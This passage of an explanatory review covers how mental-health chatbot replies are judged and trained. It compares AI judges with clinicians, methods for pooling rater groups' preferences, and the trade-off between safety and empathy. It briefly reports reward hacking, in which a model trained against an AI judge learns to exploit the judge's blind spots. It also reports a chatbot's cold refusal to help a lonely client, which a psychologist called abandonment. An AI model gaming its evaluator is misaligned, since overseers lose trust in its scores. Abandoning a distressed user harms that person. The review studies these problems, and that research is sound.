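The AI judges' failure to find faults is more worrying. The researchers asked each AI judge to copy out any problematic sentences, then counted how many of the sentences flagged by at least two professionals it had copied.

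| Fault | Flagged by two or more professionals | Found by the best AI judge | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 61 | 17 | 8 |
| Factual errors | 102 | 46 | 37 |
| Toxic language | 111 | 3 | 1 |

Five professionals rated each reply, so a sentence flagged by at least two of them was flagged by at least 40% of its raters. By that measure, the best AI judge did about as well as a typical professional on factual errors (45%), worse on medical advice (28%) and far worse on toxic language (3%, or three of 111 sentences). The comparison favours the professionals because their own flags determined which sentences counted, but this can't explain such a low result on toxic language.

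The wording of the instruction probably explains part of this. The researchers meant "toxic" to include dismissive and stigmatising language, but they asked the AI judges only for text the judges thought was toxic, which a model might take to mean insults or abuse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge on factual errors, found 46 errors in the therapists' replies but none of the 27 in the replies written by AI.

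More specific instructions didn't solve the problem. In the follow-up test, eight AI judges received a definition and an example of each fault, and their verdicts matched the professionals' 63–74% of the time. But the professionals found the fault in only about 26% of replies, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched them about 74% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. The best judge scored 0.50 out of 1. Only one professional judged each reply, though, so some mismatches may reflect that person's own habits.

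AI judges can also report too many faults. In another experiment with the same questions, GPT-4.1 flagged 97% of GPT-5's replies for suggesting specific medication, while the professionals had flagged 47%. It also flagged 82% of GPT-4's replies for speculating about symptoms, compared with the professionals' 45%. The models wrote new replies for this experiment, but differences in the replies alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large. An AI judge may give high marks when rating a reply's quality, yet apply a definition too broadly when checking for a particular fault. A developer therefore can't correct every AI judge by lowering all its scores.

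### Ranking models and scoring single replies

Badawi and colleagues compared their three experts with four AI judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts and the judges scored the same 10,000 replies. Each conversation had nine replies from AI models and one human-derived reply. The researchers report a version of the ICC that measures whether a judge and the experts rank the models consistently, even if the judge gives higher scores overall. They excluded each judge's scores for its own replies.

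| Quality | ICC across the four judges | Average gap from the experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | -0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

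The AI judges ranked models well on guidance and informativeness. They overrated empathy by more than half a point but mostly kept the models in the right order, and a developer could correct for such a consistent excess. On safety, their average scores were close to the experts', but they ranked the models unreliably.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety and relevance may need expertise that the models lack. This is possible, but the narrow range of scores probably lowered these ICCs, as it did for the Stanford psychiatrists' ratings of harm. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, though. Understanding scores had almost the same range as relevance scores, yet o4-mini's ICC was 0.87 for understanding and 0.34 for relevance.

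The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only nine models. GPT-4o's ICC for safety was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.86, which ranges from almost no to excellent consistency.

The ICCs are also based on each model's average over 1,000 conversations, so most errors on individual replies cancel out. For single replies, the published errors imply that the judges' empathy scores were typically more than a point away from the experts' on a five-point scale. These judges may therefore be good enough to identify which of two models is generally more empathic, but not to identify the more empathic of two replies to the man in the car, which is the kind of judgment preference training depends on.

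The experts' scores may not be very reliable either. The reported 80–170 hours is only enough time to review each conversation once, so the three experts probably divided the conversations among themselves. If so, nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

### VERA-MH before and after its new form

AI judges did much better on VERA-MH, but only after its developers had revised it. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians and an AI judge rated simulated conversations. The AI judge matched a clinician's rating 41% of the time on whether the chatbot asked about suicide risk and 60% on whether it was validating and collaborative. The AI judge was also more lenient than the clinicians. But the clinicians matched one another only 36–48% of the time, so no judge could have matched all of them well.

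In the later study, Bentley and colleagues gave four AI judges the same 30-item form that the trained clinicians used. Their alphas with the clinicians' consensus were 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a May 2026 paper on VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues partly credit changes to the rubric, including narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. That is plausible, but the conversations and the clinicians' training changed too, so the effect of the rubric alone is unknown.

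GPT-4o did at least as well here as the newer GPT-5.2, but on CounselBench's broad scales, GPT-5 was much better calibrated than GPT-4. Using a newer model may matter less when the form already specifies what to look for.

An AI judge can have a high overall alpha and still miss dangerous replies. When the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm", the AI judges gave the same rating 77–85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha but missed the most of these ratings, while GPT-5.2 missed the fewest despite a slightly lower alpha. A developer who cares most about catching dangerous replies might therefore prefer GPT-5.2.

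Bentley and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to be stricter than the clinicians on guiding users to human care, and more lenient on confirming risk and following AI boundaries. Each judge was very consistent with itself over five runs (alphas of 0.92 to 0.98), so running the same judge again would correct few of its mistakes.

### Why a judge can agree better with a consensus

GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' consensus (0.81) was higher than the clinicians' alpha with one another (0.77). Combining several clinicians' ratings can produce this difference by itself, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was a better judge than a clinician.

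Suppose three clinicians and an AI judge each give the correct yes/no verdict on 80% of replies, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority verdict of all three is right about 90% of the time, because a single mistake can't change it. The AI judge therefore agrees with the majority 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), more often than two clinicians agree with each other, even though it is only as accurate as each clinician.

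A fairer test compares the AI judge with individual clinicians. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and the clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the trained clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for a cheap judge, but it applies only to this rating form and these simulated conversations, and agreement doesn't show that the clinicians were right.

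Developers can use AI judges for explicit checks and reserve clinicians' time for the cases where the judges are weakest. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several AI judges rather than relying on one model to evaluate itself. Replies on which the judges disagree are good candidates for clinical review. But each of the nine CounselBench judges missed nearly all the language that professionals had flagged as toxic, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of the replies that every judge passed.

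These checks matter even more when the AI judge's scores are used for training, because an assistant can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the fixed set of preference pairs at first won more comparisons with GPT-4o, then fewer as training continued. The researchers recognised this as a known sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better replies. Continued testing on new replies revealed the decline, but GPT-4o was also the judge in those tests, so the tests would not have revealed faults that GPT-4o does not detect.

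## Ways of combining the groups' judgments

A developer with several groups of raters, human or AI, has to turn their judgments into one training signal. The usual method is to pool all the labels into one dataset and fit a single reward model. When the groups disagree, the result depends partly on how many labels each group supplied.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose clinicians and users compare replies A and B to the man in the car, and clinicians prefer A 90% of the time while users prefer B 80% of the time. The reward gap between A and B is the value that best fits the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula.

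| Source of the labels | Share preferring A | Fitted reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Users only | 20% | -1.39 |
| Half from each group | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% from clinicians, 80% from users | 34% | -0.66 |

With equal numbers of labels from each group, the reward model scores the two replies as nearly equal, although each group has a clear favourite. With 80% of the labels from users, B wins. A wins only if clinicians supply more than 43% of the labels. Users' labels will usually be cheaper, so a developer who buys as many labels as the budget allows could easily end up with the last row, and the dispute would be settled without anyone having decided it.

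Giving the groups equal weight doesn't fully solve this, because there is more than one way to do it. Averaging their votes gives a gap of 0.20, as above, while averaging their reward gaps gives 0.41, because the second method gives more influence to the more united group.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement all changed how the trained model behaved.

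Many alternatives to pooling require the developer to know who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each annotator's labels separately, but notes that major developers virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Recording each rater's group takes almost no effort during collection, and a developer may be unable to recover that information later.

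### Modelling each rater and choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make the choice of raters explicit. They worked on detecting toxic online comments, a task where people also disagree about the right label. They trained a model to predict each annotator's score for a new comment from its text, the annotator's past scores and the groups the annotator belongs to. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with this makeup, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

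When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. The model's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by an average of 0.62 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one score for everybody.

On average, 55% of a jury of six clinicians and six users would vote for A, the same as with equal pooling, so a jury would not resolve the dispute over the man in the car. But the number of labels each group supplied would no longer determine its share of the seats, and the developer could see how easily the verdict could change. If the percentages describe how many people in each group favour each reply, A would win about 52% of such juries and B 17%, and the rest would tie. The developer could also change the seats to suit the topic, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, and give some to people who have had an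 eating disorder when a message is about food.

The method needs far more raters than most mental-health studies have. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each scored by five people from a pool of 17,280, and everyone in the pool scored at least 20. The three Stanford psychiatrists scored 360 replies each, which might be enough to model each of them, but three people can't fill six seats. The jury software blocks groups that are too small, so the developer would have to recruit more clinicians. Taking the median jury's verdict also gives little protection if the model makes the same mistake about most members of a group.

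Modelling every rater can also preserve judgments that mean very little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often construct a preference on the spot, and that some labels reflect no real preference. If a tired clinician guessed on half the replies, a model of that clinician's views would include the guesses. Asking raters to judge some pairs twice would help to reveal such guessing.

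Later methods often model groups instead of individuals. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a "max-min" approach, in which developers fit a reward model to each cluster of raters and train the assistant to do as well as possible for the cluster it serves worst. Small clusters provide too little data, while large ones can hide differences among their members. Max-min helps little when replies A and B are the only options, because either one disappoints one group. It is more useful when both groups find a third reply acceptable, but it can give a small group with extreme views something close to a veto.

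### A test on emotional-support conversations

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, tested group models on 1,300 emotional-support conversations. The people seeking help had rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5 during the conversation. Such ratings from recipients are rare in this field. The researchers called users the "majority" if more than 60% of their ratings were 4 or 5, and called the rest the "minority", who accounted for 18.6% of conversations.

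An algorithm sorted users into two clusters without using these labels, and the researchers trained a separate model for each cluster to predict whether a rating would be high or low. For minority users, the best version raised the F1 score for predicting low ratings from 0.29 to 0.80. This is a large gain, but the researchers picked the best training round using the same data they used to measure it.

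The gain may also be weaker evidence about preferences than it seems. For majority users, the F1 score for low ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.08, so the model almost always failed to predict when a usually satisfied person would dislike a message. A model could produce this pattern by learning only which users are hard to please, not what they want. In a final stage, Fu and colleagues used the clusters in reinforcement learning, which beat the standard method on two versions of the model and did slightly worse on the third. Throughout, the models predicted ratings and did not write replies.

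Minority users gave high ratings to 44% of messages that reflected their feelings, reassured them or shared something personal, but to only 33% of messages that asked questions or offered suggestions and information. For majority users the figures were 94% and 91%. The difference may partly reflect when supporters chose to use each approach. Still, a developer who looked only at the majority's ratings would conclude that the kind of support hardly matters.

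### Keeping the spread of scores

A reward model can also predict how much raters will disagree about a reply. A model that predicts the variance as well as the mean can distinguish a reply that splits psychiatrists between 2 and 4 from one that everyone gives a 3. Predicting the share of raters who would give each score is better, because it shows whether raters split into two groups or are spread evenly.

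Comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate the variance. If A leads B by one point and the spread of opinion is one point, A wins as often as it would with a lead of two points and a spread of two. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by adding coarse labels that mark replies as good, normal or bad, which other reward models or AI judges can supply cheaply. Relying on them would be risky for supportive replies because AI judges miss much of what clinicians object to, so clinicians would probably need to supply at least some of the labels.

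Knowing the spread of judgments doesn't determine which reply the assistant should give. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still select a single target. Sending contested replies to a larger panel would be safer than dropping them from the training data, because at Stanford dropping them would have removed a disproportionate number of replies about hallucinations and suicide.

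### Adapting to the individual user

If users want different things, an assistant could learn what each of them prefers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does this by inferring a user's reward function from a set of their past choices, but a first-time user has none.

Current reward models are also poor at predicting what individuals want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that their accuracy fell far short of what was achievable, and that bigger models were not reliably better. When personalisation works, the benefit seems moderate. In a user study of general assistance, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that participants preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons.

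A model can appear personalised just because it has learned what most people like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how to check for this by predicting a user's choices first with the reward fitted to that user, then with the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user. The difference in accuracy measures how much personalisation adds.

For people in distress, the bigger problem is that the method may follow their preferences too closely. If the man in the car rewards replies that criticise his sister, his assistant will learn to criticise her more. His choices on a calm day may also be a poor guide to what he needs when he is in distress. It therefore makes sense to personalise qualities such as length, directness and the amount of practical advice, but not whether the assistant asks about suicide.

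### Weighing safety against empathy

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to combine what patients want with what clinicians require. They surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years, and 62.7% gave empathy their highest priority. Safety wasn't among the qualities people ranked, so the researchers added it as a clinical requirement.

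The researchers turned 150 of the survey responses into patient personas, which GPT-5 played, so the people surveyed never judged any replies. For each of 2,379 Reddit posts, 50 personas ranked five replies on each quality. The researchers combined the rankings into one vote, so despite the paper's title, the training pooled the personas' preferences. They then trained several versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had GPT-5 compare the versions' replies while playing personas that had not been used in training.

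| Training | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety, with safety as a margin | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Empathy and safety, with a joint formula | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |

The safety score of 62.6% is a win rate, meaning the average share of comparisons that the model won against the others, not the share of its replies that were safe. The table suggests that training on empathy alone makes a model somewhat less safe, and that a developer can recover the lost safety by giving up some empathy.

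Beikzadeh and colleagues' method adds up weighted scores, so gains in other qualities can outweigh a loss in safety, even though they write that safety should be a hard constraint and that their method prevents a model from trading it away. With equal weights, a reply that gains two points on empathy and loses one on safety gets a higher total score. The safety advantage also shrank when the researchers added more qualities. A version trained on five qualities plus safety had a safety win rate of 52.3%, compared with 46.8% for the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

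Six licensed clinicians then compared this version with the untrained model on 100 posts and preferred the trained model on every quality. But they agreed very little with each other, with a kappa of 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference. GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, slightly more often than a typical clinician matched the others. This is weak support for using GPT-5 as a judge, because GPT-5 picked the trained model every time.

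Instead of weighting the groups' judgments, a developer could maximise users' preferences while requiring a minimum safety score from clinicians. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that maximises one objective while keeping others above a set level, though its tests did not involve mental health. If the minimum applies only to the average score across replies, many safe replies can offset a few dangerous ones, so each reply also needs its own check.

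### Dividing the work between groups

Each group could answer a different question. Clinicians could set the minimum safety requirements, people with lived experience could judge the tone and fit of the replies that meet them, and peer supporters could judge the non-clinical support.

| Group | What it decides | Question about the man in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Whether a reply is safe enough | Does it ask about suicide? |
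| People with lived experience | Which of the safe replies they would rather receive | Which way of asking would keep you talking? |
| Peer supporters | Whether everyday support is usable and leaves him in charge | Could he really ring a friend from the car? |

If the clinicians require a question about suicide, B fails, even though 80% of users in the hypothetical example prefer it. Rather than settle for A, the developer can have the assistant write several new replies that include the question, perhaps also addressing what happened in the car, as B does, and let people with lived experience choose among them. Pooling the votes on A and B could only have selected one of those two replies.

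*What Users Cannot See* recommends a similar layered approach, in which user ratings show whether a reply feels helpful, clinically informed measures check for specific behaviours and AI judges extend those checks to many conversations. Lay raters often miss endorsement, so trained raters would check for it. None of the studies described here has tested the full arrangement with clinicians, patients and peer supporters, so the case for it rests on what each group can observe.

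### A disclaimer that some require and others find cold

Combining the groups' judgments is difficult when they disagree about what counts as safety. One Stanford psychiatrist required an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI, while another accepted a reply that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues note that users can find generic disclaimers invalidating when the chatbot also declines to engage.

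Much of the decision depends on who draws the line between safety and tone. If the stricter psychiatrist's rule became a minimum requirement, at least 332 of the 360 Stanford replies would fail, leaving at most 28 for people with lived experience to judge. Under the other psychiatrist's rule, most would probably pass, and the reminder would become a matter of tone.

Clinicians could state what the disclaimer is meant to achieve, and people with lived experience could then choose the wording. Clinicians might require that users know they are talking to an AI and know where to find a person. "I am an AI and not a mental-health professional" meets the first requirement but gives the man in the car nothing else. "I'm an AI, so I can't sit with you, but is there someone who could?" also states the limit and turns his attention to people who might help. A peer supporter might point out that his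 sister is the person he least wants to hear from, even though she seems the obvious one to call.

It is still unclear how often to repeat the reminder. The stricter psychiatrist might want it in every reply, but the user may feel dismissed by the tenth repetition. Researchers could test this by giving some people one reminder and others a reminder in every reply, then asking what they thought they had been talking to and whether they would use it again. If one reminder works as well as many, there is little safety reason to repeat it; otherwise, someone has to weigh the benefit of repeating it against the risk that users feel dismissed.

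Clinicians can also regard coldness as unsafe. In a simulated session that Iftikhar and colleagues studied, a client wrote that they felt lonely and that it was "too depressing". The chatbot replied that it was unable to help and suggested a professional or a trusted person. This reply doesn't pretend to be therapy and refers the client elsewhere, so it might well satisfy the more lenient Stanford psychiatrist. But a psychologist called it abandonment and wanted the chatbot to compassionately give a crisis number and explain the limits of its training. A minimum standard may therefore need to include some warmth, rather than leaving warmth entirely to the people who judge tone.

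### Peer counsellors and psychologists in one study

In Iftikhar and colleagues' study, peer counsellors and psychologists divided the work. The seven peer counsellors ran 110 of the 137 sessions on themselves and discussed the problems in 60 group meetings, which a researcher observed without advising them. The three psychologists independently reviewed the other 27 sessions, which were simulated.

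The researchers combined the judgments themselves by sorting both groups' comments into 41 categories. Three of them, including one with expertise in clinical psychology, then reduced these to 15 types of ethical violation. The researchers linked these types to professional codes such as the American Psychological Association's.

The groups noticed different things partly because they had different tasks. A peer counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about abuse by a woman but let through similar messages about a man. Someone who only read finished transcripts would probably have missed this. The psychologists all objected when a chatbot reinforced a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born.

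A problem could make the list even if only one group reported it. This is a sensible rule for finding faults, because overlooking a real danger is usually worse than checking for one that turns out to be minor. But it doesn't work for choosing between replies. The list includes both coldness in a crisis and excessive validation but doesn't rank them, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a slightly cold reply is better than one that validates too much.

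No patients took part in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues, who call for including them in future work. Their absence matters most for "deceptive empathy". The practitioners objected to chatbots that say "I understand", while most of the people in Beikzadeh and colleagues' survey put empathy first. These views are compatible, since a reply can be warm without claiming to share a feeling. But if clinicians made the phrase a safety violation, people with lived experience would never get to compare replies with and without it.

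### The case for a single standard

All these methods are more complicated than one rubric and one score, and the most important reason to prefer something simple is accountability. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that human therapists are professionally liable for malpractice while chatbots are not, and they suggest certification, regular audits and penalties. An auditor can check a reply against one written standard, but would find it much harder to audit a jury whose makeup changes with the topic or a reward function fitted to one user.

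A single standard also needs less data, and a small company can maintain it. In a crisis, consistency is valuable in itself. If two people send the same suicidal message, the AI should ask both about their safety, even if one has disliked such questions before.

Jafari and colleagues reply that averaging experts' ratings is already a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. A standard that favors ending conversations early and referring users elsewhere may fail people who can't get professional care, while one that favors continuing longer may fail people in immediate danger. An average of the two may not match any clinician's idea of good care.

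This is a strong argument against averaging judgments without looking at who disagrees, but a weaker one against a single standard that someone has chosen openly and can defend. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers analyse different outlooks separately, weight them to suit the product and disclose whose views they used. Developers could then give peer supporters' views more weight for a tool that helps peer supporters write than for a crisis chatbot.

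A standard can also be firm about some things and flexible about others. A developer could require every reply to a message like the man's to ask about suicide, record that clinicians set this rule over the objections of many users, and let people with lived experience choose the words. If the rule drove people away, the developer would know which decision to revisit. If the assistant had instead been trained on a pooled dataset in which users happened to supply 80% of the labels, it would have learned to prefer B without anyone having recorded a decision to that effect.
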